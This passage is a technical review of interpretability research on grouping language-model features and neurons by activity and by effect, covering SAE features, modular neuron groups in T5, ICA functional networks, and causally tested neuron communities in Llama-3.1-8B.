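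However, their method doesn't transfer easily to other dictionaries. When they applied it to transcoders, swaps between translation languages succeeded only 27% of the time. For some prompts, they could switch off nearly all the strongest features without changing the answer. They think this is partly because the transcoders fail to reconstruct some of the relevant information.

### Grouping by effect

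Features that fire together may still push the answer in different directions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group components by their effects as well as by what activates them. They work with MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters. On each prompt, they estimate how much each input token contributes to a neuron's activity and how much the neuron contributes to each of the five most likely next tokens. The similarity of two neurons is

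2ab / (a + b)

where a is the cosine between their input profiles and b the cosine between their output profiles, with negative values set to zero. The researchers average this over prompts and apply spectral clustering. The formula gives a high score only if both cosines are high. With a at 0.9 and b at 0.1, it gives 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5.

Arora and colleagues chose this formula because neurons with similar inputs often had opposite effects on the answer. When they applied standard clustering methods to the combined input and output profiles, 10% to 23% of the pairs within clusters had effects of opposite sign on every token measured. Their own method reduced this to 0.1% or less, as expected, since the formula gives such pairs a similarity of zero. Its clusters are not sharply separated, though. With 64 clusters, the silhouette score was only 0.19 on a scale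 from −1 to 1. This score compares each neuron's similarity to its own cluster with its similarity to the nearest other cluster.

Some of these clusters had clear effects. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Ablating a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Ablating another cluster, which suppresses southern capitals, raised "Austin" to 98.4%. A method that looked only at activity could easily merge neurons from these two clusters, since both respond to a question about a southern state. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) makes a similar distinction when it instructs a language model to form separate groups of features for a word, features that promote it and features that suppress it.

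The effect of even a single feature can vary from prompt to prompt. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured this at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, using three types of SAE with about 65,000 features each. They removed one feature at a time in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. They counted a feature as having one stable effect if the directions of these changes had an average cosine of at least 0.8 between contexts.

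They distinguish two kinds of feature. Value-like features carry fixed information, such as which country a city is in. Pointer-like features support an operation whose result depends on the prompt, such as copying a word from earlier in the text. To find pointer-like features, they selected features that were active in at least 90% of a task's examples.

In a task where the prompt assigns labels to words, ablating nine of these features together lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating random sets of nine features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. But across all tasks and SAEs, only 3 of the 239 pointer-like features had one stable effect. This makes sense because a feature that helps copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to promote different words each time.

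The effects of value-like features were more regular but rarely had a single direction. Of the 10,632 features with enough data, only 25 had one stable effect. Depending on the type of SAE, between 14% and 36% had effects largely confined to a few directions. For example, switching off a feature for France might make "Japan" more likely in one sentence and "Spanish" more likely in another.

A feature's effects are hard to summarise by an average when they differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose a feature helps to copy a different word in each of 100 prompts, and its effects are equally large and perpendicular to one another. Their average is only a tenth as long as each effect, so a method based on averages could overlook the feature. Comparing features prompt by prompt, as Arora and colleagues do for neurons, would still detect two features that do the same job.

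These studies suggest that groups of features based on activity only partly match groups based on effect. A set of features chosen because they activate together can redirect an answer or support a task, but the individual features may have different effects. Hoang and colleagues did not group features by effect, so their results can't show how closely the two groupings agree. A direct test would cluster the same features once by activity and once by effect, prompt by prompt, and score the agreement with the AMI.

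## Grouping neurons by function and by shared activity

Arora and colleagues grouped the neurons behind particular answers, while other researchers have tried to divide all of a model's neurons into large groups. Grouping neurons avoids the uncertainty that a separately trained SAE adds, because neurons are part of the model itself, but each neuron may still mix several features. Some researchers score neurons on small tests and check whether neurons that do well on the same tests fall into the same group. Others use a method from brain imaging to look for neurons whose activity rises and falls together. In both cases the researchers choose the number of groups, so the groups could partly reflect that choice.

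### Scoring each neuron on 576 tests

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, studied T5, an older Google model with an encoder that reads a text and a decoder that writes the answer. They scored the encoder's neurons on three kinds of test:

- 529 tests of word sense, which ask whether a sentence uses a word in one sense or another
- 39 tests of factual relations, which mix true facts with false ones made by swapping in the wrong person, place or thing
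- 8 tests from standard language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive

For each sentence, they took the neuron's highest activity on any token. They ranked the sentences by this number and computed the average precision, which is high if the positive examples come first. If two of four sentences are positive examples and they rank first and third, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. They also scored the reversed ranking and kept the better result, so scores run from 0.5 (useless) to 1 (perfect).

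The best of several thousand neurons will score above 0.5 by chance, so the researchers compared T5 with copies that had random weights. The best neurons in the trained model scored much higher. On the task tests, the best scores rose from layer to layer, while those for word senses and relations varied little.

Next, Zhang and colleagues took the top 1% of neurons in each layer for every test. Two tests of the same kind shared more of these neurons than two tests of different kinds. But tests of relations and tests of tasks also shared far more than the 1% that chance predicts, so "knowledge neurons" and "task neurons" partly overlap. They acknowledge that their three categories may not suit the model.

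*Configurable Foundation Models* (2024) applies a similar score to two newer models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, using seven categories such as coding, translation and ethics. One category, "knowledge", combines biology, geography, law and other subjects, so the scores cannot distinguish between these subjects.

### Dividing a layer without changing the model

The researchers grouped the neurons using a method from their earlier paper, *MoEfication* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2021), which converted ordinary feedforward layers into mixtures of experts. A mixture of experts consists of several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token to save computation.

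The conversion is possible because the output of a feedforward layer is, apart from a constant, the sum of its neurons' contributions. The order of the terms doesn't affect the sum, so one can sort the neurons into groups and add up the groups instead. The output changes only if the router skips some groups. The 2023 study skips none, so its divided T5 produces the same output as the original.

Zhang and colleagues proposed two ways of dividing a layer's neurons into groups of equal size. The first applies k-means to the neurons' reading directions. The second builds a graph with stronger links between neurons that are often active together, then divides it so that most of the link weight falls inside the groups.

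In the 2023 study, each layer has 16 groups. The researchers took this number from the Switch Transformer, a Google model with built-in experts that they analysed alongside T5, and not from any property of T5. They used a version of the Switch Transformer with 16 experts to limit computation. The proportions they report match the base version of T5, which has about 200 million parameters and 3,072 neurons per layer, which gives 192 neurons per group.

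### Comparing with random groups and random weights

If the groups are meaningful, the top neurons for one kind of test should be concentrated in a few of them. The researchers counted how often each group's neurons ranked in the top 1% across all tests of a kind. They called a group functional if placing neurons in groups at random would produce such a high count less than once in 1,000 times. The table gives the share of groups in T5 that were functional. The number in brackets is the ratio of these groups' count to the count they would have if the top neurons were spread evenly.

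| Weights | Groups | Word senses | Relations | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 1.6% (0.26) | 0.1% (0.03) | 0.1% (0.02) |
| Trained | Random | 25.2% (1.20) | 6.1% (1.03) | 0.7% (0.22) |
| Trained | From the conversion method | 33.8% (2.00) | 21.4% (2.69) | 12.0% (3.28) |

The bracketed numbers for random groups are averages over 1,000 divisions. They can fall below 1 because a division with no functional group counts as 0.

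The middle row is the fairest comparison. A quarter of the random groups count as functional for word senses because the tests are not independent. A neuron that does well on one pair of senses often does well on others, so all its top places go to the same group. Compared with this baseline, the gain is modest for word senses and large for tasks. If the top places on the eight task tests were spread evenly, each group of 192 neurons would hold about 15, but the functional groups held about 50.

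However, the grouping method itself makes some concentration likely. Two neurons with nearly the same reading direction respond to the same sentences, so they score alike on every test. Neurons that are often active together also tend to have similar scores. The table therefore shows that similar neurons do well on similar tests, but not that each group works as a unit. It also lacks a useful control, a model with random weights whose neurons are grouped by the same method.

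### Disturbing the groups

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the groups matter by adding random noise to the activity of the highest-scoring groups in the last four layers. For this test, they divided each layer into 96 groups instead of 16. Adding noise to 10% of the groups in those four layers, or about 3% of all groups, reduced average accuracy by nearly 30%, to no better than guessing.

Once the share of disturbed neurons in those layers exceeded 6%, disturbing groups did more damage than disturbing the same number of individually high-scoring neurons. The researchers conclude that the neurons in a group cooperate. This is plausible, but they compared the groups only with neurons chosen individually, by score or at random. Disturbing low-scoring groups would have shown whether the damage depends on what a group does or only on disturbing similar neurons together.

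The experiment also provides little evidence about whether the groups are specialised. The researchers chose the groups using four tasks, but accuracy also fell on five others. They did not check whether the model could still tell word senses apart or recognise true facts.

The Switch Transformer allowed a more direct test, since its router already chooses one expert per token. The researchers restricted this choice in the last four layers and fine-tuned the model on seven tasks. Without restrictions, the model averaged 73.2%. Restricting it to functional experts raised the average to 74.5%, while restricting it to the same number of other experts lowered it only slightly, to 72.8%.

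### When the groups settle during training

The researchers also trained the base version of T5 from scratch for 200,000 steps and saved a copy every 5,000. They ranked the groups by their scores on each test and compared each copy's ranking with the next copy's. The correlation between successive rankings reached 0.9 after about 15% of training for groups, and after about 75% for single neurons.

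A group's score is the average of its neurons' scores, so it fluctuates less than a single neuron's score. Averaging does not explain the whole difference, because random groups, whose scores are also averages, settled later than the real ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a transformer first forms a modular structure and then learns each neuron's function.

That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the measurements. The researchers took the groups from the final copy of the model, so they did not test whether an early copy would divide the same way. Two copies 5,000 steps apart can also be very similar even if the ranking changes a lot over the rest of training. The results suggest that neurons that end up in the same group reach much of their joint ranking early, while individual neurons are still changing rank.

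### Whether the layers have natural divisions

The success of the conversion might suggest that the layers already consist of experts. In the 2021 study, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned T5-Large, which has about 700 million parameters, and let it use only 20% of its neurons at a time. The table gives the restricted model's accuracy on RACE, a reading comprehension test on which the full model scored 81.3%.

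| Groups | Trained router | Router that knows which neurons will be active |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| By reading direction | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| By shared activity | 79.0% | 80.8% |

With the ideal router, random groups did almost as well as the others. The conversion works mainly because few neurons are active at once. In this model, 90% of inputs activate fewer than 5% of the neurons. Good groups mostly make routing easier. The researchers chose 32 neurons per group for engineering reasons, to balance accuracy against routing overhead.

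More recent conversion methods divide the layers differently. *ExpertWeaver* (2026) puts the most active neurons into shared experts that serve all inputs and clusters the rest by activity into equal-sized groups. *MLPMoE* (2025) splits the weights without any clustering or sample text. *Spectral-MoE* (2026) describes a method that learns the groups and the router together. Qiu, Huang and Fu (2023), in *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned ordinary models, including one with 30 billion parameters, as mixtures of experts. Evidently, a conversion can be useful without finding a unique set of groups.

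*Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) found that sparse mixtures of experts approximate ordinary feedforward layers well on a model's real activations but not on random Gaussian inputs. This supports the idea that the layers do a sparse computation on real text, which gives methods for grouping neurons some structure to exploit, but it doesn't single out one way to divide the layers.

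Training can also create clearer groups. *EMO* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model trained to route all tokens in a document to experts from the same pool. The resulting sets of experts corresponded more to subjects than to surface patterns in the text. This result does not show whether ordinary models contain such groups.

Whole neurons may not be the best units to sort, either. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* compares ways of separating syntax from meaning in a language model's internal representation. On a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (complete separation), sorting the representation's individual entries scored 0.33 for syntax and 0.16 for meaning. Rotating the representation first raised these scores to 0.85 and 0.67. (The model is listed as GPT-2 XL in the text but Pythia-410M in the caption.) The entries belong to a representation averaged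 over the sentence, not to the hidden layer of an MLP, so the result doesn't directly contradict the groups in T5. The scores measure how well each part finds similar sentences, not the effect of removing it.

### A method from brain imaging

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in thousands of small volumes of the brain. Neuroscientists use independent component analysis (ICA) to find sets of volumes whose signals change together, which they call functional networks. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applies ICA to language models, treating each token as a moment in time and each unit as a volume of the brain.

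ICA assumes that the recordings X are a mixture of independent signals S, so that X = AS, where A says how strongly each signal appears in each unit. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on text and record every unit's output on every token.
2. Subtract the averages and transform the recordings into new variables that are uncorrelated and equally variable.
3. Find the combination of these variables whose values look least like a bell curve. Adding independent signals together usually brings the result closer to a bell curve, just as the total of several dice does, so a combination far from one is more likely to be a single signal.
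4. Repeat until there are as many components as the user asked for, keeping each uncorrelated with the others.
5. For each component, keep the units with the largest weights in A. These units form one functional network.

A unit can belong to several networks or to none, unlike in the division of T5. But the user still chooses the number of components and the membership cut-off.

In this study, Liu and colleagues' units are the individual values that each MLP layer adds to the residual stream, not neurons in the usual sense. GPT-2 small has 9,216 of these values, a quarter of its number of neurons. Masking one blocks whatever any neuron in that layer would have written to that entry of the stream.

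### Masking the networks

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on eight tests and extracted ten networks, which together contained less than 2% of the outputs. They compared masking all ten with masking 15% of the outputs at random. The scores are accuracies, except on SQuAD, where the score measures overlap with the correct answer.

| Test | No masking | Random 15% masked | Ten networks masked |
|---|---|---|---|
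| News topics (AG News) | 86.1% | 84.9% | 55.6% |
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 91.6% | 90.8% | 54.4% |
| Grammatical sentences (CoLA) | 77.8% | 73.8% | 57.7% |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 79.4% | 79.4% | 73.8% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 87.6% | 87.2% | 81.0% |
| Logical relation of two sentences (MNLI) | 68.5% | 68.8% | 60.0% |
| Whether a passage answers a question (QNLI) | 87.5% | 85.7% | 68.1% |
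| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 34.0% | 31.5% | 13.4% |

The networks contain important outputs, but most of the damage from masking seems to come from a few networks. On AG News, masking one network of 36 outputs reduced accuracy to 57.5%, while six of the ten networks each lowered it by at most 2.3 points when masked.

The effect was stronger in larger models. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, masking ten networks reduced accuracy on film reviews from 84% to 0%. Guessing between two answers would give about 50%, so the model had evidently stopped producing usable answers. Results for ChatGLM3-6B were similar on most tests. Liu and colleagues do not report results from random masking for these two models.

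A few essential units could explain such a collapse, whether or not they form networks. Ji, Chen and colleagues (*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, 2026) looked for units that are strongly active on four very different prompts. They count every row or column of a weight matrix as a unit, including those in attention. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, switching off 90 such units, or 0.007% of the total, reduced accuracy to zero on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, coding and multilingual problems. Switching off 90 random units barely changed the results. Replacing the 90 units' activity with its average also caused a collapse, so the model depends on how their activity varies.

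ICA networks may well include units of this kind, since both methods favour large activity. Random masking cannot rule this out, because it usually masks few such units. A better control would mask the same number of the most active outputs, chosen without ICA, or remove those outputs from the networks before masking the rest.

Liu and colleagues also did the reverse experiment, masking everything except the outputs in the networks. On AG News, keeping the 86 outputs from ten components gave 68.5% accuracy, and keeping the 830 outputs from 128 components gave 84.6%. They estimate that a model needs only about 10% of its outputs, though GPT-2 needed over 20% on QNLI. They do not compare this with keeping an equal number of random or highly active outputs.

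### Whether the same networks recur

If the networks are a property of the model, they should reappear on new text. The researchers extracted ten template networks from 100 samples, then ran ICA separately on another 100 samples of each type of text. They counted two networks as a match if more than 20% of the distinct units across both were shared. Two networks of 30 units each could therefore match by sharing as few as 11.

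GPT-2 had hundreds of matches. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one template recurred in news, Wikipedia articles, mathematics problems and code. Two others matched almost only code, and a fourth matched everything except code. This split resembles the boundary between code and prose that Li and colleagues found among SAE features, although their code lobe also covered mathematics. The difference may arise because the mathematics problems here are mostly written in ordinary sentences.

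ChatGLM3-6B had only 19 matches across all ten templates and four types of text. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten components are too few. If so, the ten networks found in that model reflect the chosen number of components more than any natural division. The study does not estimate how many matches would occur by chance, or test whether using more components would produce more matches.

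### Using the networks to prune models

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks*, used ICA to decide which neurons to keep when shrinking a model. They analysed the hidden neurons of each MLP layer separately and measured the damage from pruning with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Pruning method | Vicuna-7B, 20% pruned | LLaMA2-7B-chat, 20% pruned | Vicuna-7B, 30% pruned | LLaMA2-7B-chat, 30% pruned |
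|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA networks | 16.4 | 18.0 | 26.0 | 29.0 |
| FLAP | 16.7 | 18.3 | 24.8 | 29.5 |
| LLM-Pruner | 27.3 | 28.6 | 42.9 | 51.3 |

Before pruning, the perplexities were 11.3 for Vicuna and 11.6 for LLaMA2. FLAP does about as well, although it scores neurons by how much their activity fluctuates and does not look for networks. The table gives FLAP's results without an added correction that the researchers tested separately. The researchers did not compare against random pruning.

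The procedure also discards most of the information about groups. It runs ICA 80 times per layer and extracts 128 networks each time, which makes 10,240 networks for a layer of 11,008 neurons in LLaMA2-7B. It then combines these into a single list of neurons that were prominent in at least one network, so good pruning results are only weak evidence that the networks themselves are real.

Liu and colleagues chose 128 components after trying several numbers on a small sample. With Vicuna, perplexity was 22.3 for 10 components, 23.2 for 64, 18.9 for 128, 18.5 for 256 and 20.2 for 512. These results are not evidence of a natural number of networks, and the researchers suspect that ICA failed to converge at 512.

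### Recognising related models

In *FNF*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) used functional networks to detect whether one model derives from another. They ran both models on the same ten Wikipedia samples and extracted 64 networks from each, using the outputs of whole transformer blocks. They averaged each network's activity on every token and correlated these averages between models. The score is the highest correlation among all 4,096 pairs of networks.

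| Models compared | Relation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-7B-chat | Fine-tuned version | 0.95 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and Llemma-7B | Further training on 700 billion tokens | 0.83 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B | Fine-tuned version of LLaMA2 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Same family, different size | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Same family, different size | 0.46 |
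| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and LLaMA3-8B | Unrelated | 0.38 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and Amber | Same architecture, trained separately | 0.30 |

The method separates most related models from unrelated ones, and still does so after the researchers remove half of a model's parameters. But a high score requires only one good match, so the other 63 networks in each model could be entirely different. The highest of 4,096 correlations will also usually be above zero by chance. The study includes no masking experiment to show what the matching networks do.

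Amber's low score can also be explained without assuming that the groups are meaningful. A fine-tuned model inherits the axes of its residual stream from the original, so a set of entries keeps much the same activity after fine-tuning. A separately trained model can store the same information along different axes, and averaging the same entries would then give a different signal. The networks could therefore be used to identify a model's ancestry even if the division into 64 were arbitrary.

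## Neuron communities found from ten million prompts

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire studied Llama-3.1-8B. They collected the neurons that mattered most for each prediction across ten million prompts and looked for ones that kept appearing together. They found thousands of candidate groups, which they tested on new text. This approach gives much smaller groups than those of Zhang and colleagues, who sorted every neuron in a layer, or Liu and colleagues, who chose the number of networks in advance.

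### From prompts to candidate groups

Each prompt is a passage of ordinary text that stops at some token, and the model predicts the next one. Half the prompts came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, a quarter from English Wikipedia, and a quarter from FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. The researchers added nearly 500,000 prompts for behaviours that were likely to depend on few neurons, such as grammar in four other languages, source code and quiz questions.

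For each prompt, they scored every neuron at the last position:

a = | h × ∂ log p(ŷ) / ∂h |

Here h is the neuron's activity and ŷ is the model's most likely next token. The derivative is the rate at which that token's log-probability changes with h, so the product estimates the effect of switching the neuron off. A neuron with an activity of 2 and a derivative of 0.3 scores 0.6, so switching it off should multiply the token's probability by about e^−0.6, or 0.55. This is only an estimate, because the derivative may change as the activity falls to zero. The score is positive whether the neuron raises or lowers the token's probability.

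The search for groups then has four steps:

1. For each prompt, list the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, which gives 150 neurons out of 430,080. The last two layers are left out because the effects there seem to come from many more neurons.
2. For each pair of neurons, count the prompts that list both. Convert the count to a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds what chance predicts from how often each neuron appears.
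3. Link the pair if they share at least five prompts and the z-score is at least 8, and use the z-score as the weight of the link.
4. Run the Leiden algorithm at six resolutions, from 32 to 1,024, and pool the communities of up to 128 neurons.

The researchers also removed 17 "always-on" neurons from the communities. Each of these was on the list for more than 20% of prompts.

The z-score prevents common neurons from being linked to everything. If two neurons are each listed for 10,000 of the ten million prompts, they would share an average of 10 prompts by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3.2, and would need to share about 36 to be linked. Two neurons that are each listed for a million prompts would share 100,000 by chance and need only about 2.5% more. The threshold therefore still links some common neurons that are only weakly related.

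The resolution setting removes many of these. Instead of modularity, Shilov and colleagues maximise a score called the Constant Potts Model, which in its usual form is

Σ [ w − γ n(n − 1)/2 ]

where the sum runs over the communities, w is the total link weight inside a community, n is its number of neurons and γ is the resolution. Since n(n − 1)/2 is the number of pairs, a community raises the score only if its average pair has a weight above γ. At a resolution of 256, two neurons that are each listed for 10,000 prompts would have to share about 820 of them. The formula doesn't contain the size of the whole graph, so it avoids modularity's resolution limit.

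### Three causal tests

Neurons that matter for the same predictions might still contribute different things, or contribute little as a group. The researchers therefore tested the communities on almost nine million more prompts. In each test, they set some neurons to zero at the last position and measured the KL divergence from the model's normal prediction.

| Test | Neurons switched off in the tested layers | Required KL divergence |
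|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All MLP neurons except the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All MLP neurons except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |

If the model is certain of a token, an intervention that halves the token's probability gives a KL divergence of about 0.69, and one that lowers it to 82% gives about 0.2. A community therefore passes if removing it changes the model's predictions substantially and keeping only that community changes them little.

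Without the third test, a group of neurons could count as "sufficient" only because its layer hardly affects the prediction. Switching off the rest of such a layer changes little, whichever group is kept.

A community may pass a test in some of its layers and fail it in others, so the researchers tested different stretches of layers separately. They counted a prompt as explained if at least one community passed all three tests in the same set of layers.

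### Six neurons that make "an" work

One community makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". It passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in the article "an". This shows that the community rarely matters elsewhere, but not how often it matters after "an". To measure that, the researchers drew 8,000 random prompts ending in "an" and tested the six members in layers 2 to 14, each in a different layer.

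| Neurons switched off in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| The six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All except four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All except the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The top token's normal probability averaged 0.57, so a change of 0.42 is very large. The six layers contain 86,016 neurons, and on most of these prompts the model needs only ten of them at the last position. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model normally predicts "essential" with 75% probability. Without the six neurons, its top prediction is "crucial" at 33%. The meaning hardly changes, but "crucial" doesn't fit after "an", which suggests that the community controls the form of the next word while other components determine its meaning.

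Removing six neurons does more damage than removing nearly all the neurons in these layers, possibly because the remaining neurons keep promoting words that suit the sentence but not the article. Removing those neurons as well would stop this.

Removing six random neurons changed most predictions very little. This is a weak control, since most neurons have almost no effect on any given prediction. A stronger control would have been to remove six neurons with high scores on the same prompts.

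The researchers then tested all 64 subsets of the six neurons on 100 prompts where the community had passed. In every test, they kept all other neurons in the six layers off, except the always-on ones.

| Neurons kept | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 4.56 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
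| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All six | 0.06 |

The neuron in layer 14 can produce most of the effect alone, but the other five can produce nearly all of it without that neuron. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. A researcher who removed one neuron at a time would conclude that none of the six matters. The six neurons seem to carry partial copies of one signal, any few of which are enough, rather than perform different functions.

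Other communities depend much more on single neurons. One community of seven neurons helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text. Removing one of them, in layer 23, raised the average KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Passing the tests therefore doesn't show whether a community's neurons each contribute part of the effect, duplicate one another's effects, or add little to the effect of one important neuron.

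### How much text the communities cover

At least one community passed the tests on 10.3% of the held-out prompts. The share falls when a single community has to pass in more layers at once:

| Requirement | Share of held-out prompts |
|---|---|
| At least 1 layer | 10.3% |
| At least 4 layers | 8.7% |
| At least 12 layers | 3.3% |
| At least 1 layer, with at most 16 neurons in the community | 6.7% |
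| At least 8 layers, with at most 16 neurons in the community | 2.5% |

"Explained" refers only to the contribution of the tested layers at the last position, so these figures do not mean that the communities account for a tenth of what the model does. When a community passes in one layer, the MLP neurons in the other 31 layers keep working, as do every attention head and everything at earlier positions. A community that passes in twelve layers still leaves the MLPs of 20 layers untouched. The tests also treat a set of layers as a whole, so some layers in the set may matter little for the prediction.

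Chance accounts for part of the coverage. In a smaller run with one million prompts, the researchers shuffled neurons between communities within each layer. This preserved each community's size and layers, and the number of communities each neuron belonged to. The shuffled communities covered 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones.

The shuffled groups are a good null model because they use the same neurons and change only the grouping. The real communities do more than three times as well, so the grouping matters. Shuffled groups probably pass at all because some neurons are so important for certain predictions that any group containing one of them will pass. If so, some of the real communities' coverage also comes from single neurons. The study reports the shuffled figure only for the one-layer requirement. The same comparison for four or twelve layers would better show how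 much the grouping adds.

Coverage depended heavily on how the researchers scored neurons. Ranking them by activity alone gave only 2.5% to 2.7%, slightly below the shuffled communities, while ranking by the derivative alone gave 6.3%. Scores based on effect are expected to do better, since the tests also measure effects. The result is still a reason for caution about methods that group neurons by shared activity, because the most active neurons are often not the ones that matter for the prediction.

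The best single resolution setting, 256, covered 5.7% of prompts, and the six settings together covered 10.3%. Adding eight more settings raised this only to 10.4%, so a finer search over resolutions would find little more. The researchers also found that the communities depend on the text used to build the graph, and they do not treat 10.3% as an upper limit.

### What the communities do

Most communities are small, typically with fewer than ten neurons in two or three layers. The table gives some examples.

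| Function | Size | Text before the prediction | Normal top prediction | Without the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose "is" or "are" after "there" | 9 neurons in 9 layers | "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there" | are (100%) | is (65%) |
| Complete "each other" | 6 neurons in 5 layers | "farmers often come together to help" | each (81%) | their (67%) |
| Suppress "fraction" | 2 neurons in 1 layer | "we could conceivably give" | fractions (21%) | fractions (74%) |
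| Copy a name | 7 neurons in 4 layers | A warning about malware disguised as Delta.exe | Delta (100%) | location (85%) |
| Add | 8 neurons in 2 layers | A report of 43 cases, 40 of them at the border | three (88%) | four (65%) |
| Multiply | 42 neurons in 4 layers | "799 = 17 x" | 47 (100%) | 43 (51%) |

Shilov and colleagues classified the 5,281 communities that they found at a resolution of 256 and that passed on at least ten held-out prompts. For each community, they gave a language model, gpt-5.6-terra, up to 100 prompts with the predictions before and after removing the community. The model chose one of 23 labels, which the researchers combined into eight classes.

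| Class | Share of the covered prompts | Share of communities |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 31.3% | 42.3% |
| Token suppression | 19.6% | 19.5% |
| Formatting | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| Grammar | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Completing parts of words | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Topic vocabulary | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Other | 2.5% | 5.3% |

A few grammar communities cover many prompts because articles and verb endings occur in nearly every sentence. Topic communities promote the vocabulary of a field, such as football or abstract algebra, and each matters for few prompts. All communities at this resolution cover 5.7% of the held-out prompts, so the topic communities cover less than 0.2% of them. The class for retrieval and computation combines arithmetic, copying from the context and recall of facts, so the share for recall of facts alone is smaller than 3.7%.

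The labelling rules probably make the topic class look smaller than it is. Under the instructions, the language model should choose the topic label only when almost no other label fits. A community that promotes one word in medical texts would therefore count under common phrases, even though it responds to a subject. The instructions also include how often two of the other labels should occur, based on a manual review of 1,378 communities. The researchers warn that labels may be wrong or too broad and treat the classes as an illustration, but the coverage figures do not depend on the labels.

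The classes are concentrated in different layers. Communities that suppress tokens are mostly in the last layers, while those that complete words are most common in layer 0. Communities for retrieval and computation are most common around layers 17 to 22. Grammar neurons mostly lie in layer 18 or later, so the "an" community, in layers 2 to 14, is unusually early.

### The 28 addition neurons

A method that searches without a target needs to be checked against groups found in other ways. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, had already found such a group in the same model. They studied ordinary sums and questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "What month is six months after August?"

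They first looked for a small subspace of the residual stream that holds the answer. To do this, they trained a set of directions so that copying the contents of the subspace from one prompt to another would change the answer in the way arithmetic predicts. They then looked for neurons in layer 18 that write into the subspace, using the score

ω = ‖Rd‖ / ‖d‖

where d is the neuron's writing direction and Rd is the part of it inside the subspace. Only 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons scored above 0.4 for addition, a threshold that the researchers chose by eye. Nearly all the neurons that met it for months, weekdays and hours were among these 28.

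| Task | Normal accuracy | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | The 28 switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of numbers up to 100 | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% |
| Months, up to 12 ahead | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% |
| Weekdays, up to 7 ahead | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% |
| Hours, up to 24 ahead | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% |

The model evidently works out 8 + 6 = 14 for the question about August and then turns 14 into February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the subspace from that question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14 and never answered with a month.

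The 28 neurons form six clusters, whose activity repeats with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 as the sum increases. A neuron with a period of 10 responds alike to sums of 4, 14 and 24, so its cluster represents the last digit. For 18 + 4, the clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20 represent remainders of 0, 2, 2 and 2, and the longer periods help to distinguish 22 from 2 or 42. Each cluster's output directions are perpendicular to those of the other clusters. Switching off only the two neurons with a period of 2 shifts probability to neighbouring answers of the opposite parity.

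The parts of these clusters contribute different information, unlike those of the "an" community. The clusters also illustrate that the geometry of a concept may reveal little about the computation. The model represents months on a circle at the positions where they appear in the text. But at the last position, where the model does the addition in layer 18, Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find such a circle until layers 22 to 25.

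Shilov and colleagues checked whether their scores identify the same neurons. They ranked the neurons in layer 18 by average score on 256 arithmetic prompts of each type. For addition, the top 40 included 17 of the 28 neurons that mattered. It included 20 of 26 for hours, 13 of 16 for months and 14 of 15 for weekdays. Forty neurons chosen at random would include fewer than 0.1 of the 28 addition neurons on average, so the score finds far more of them than chance would.

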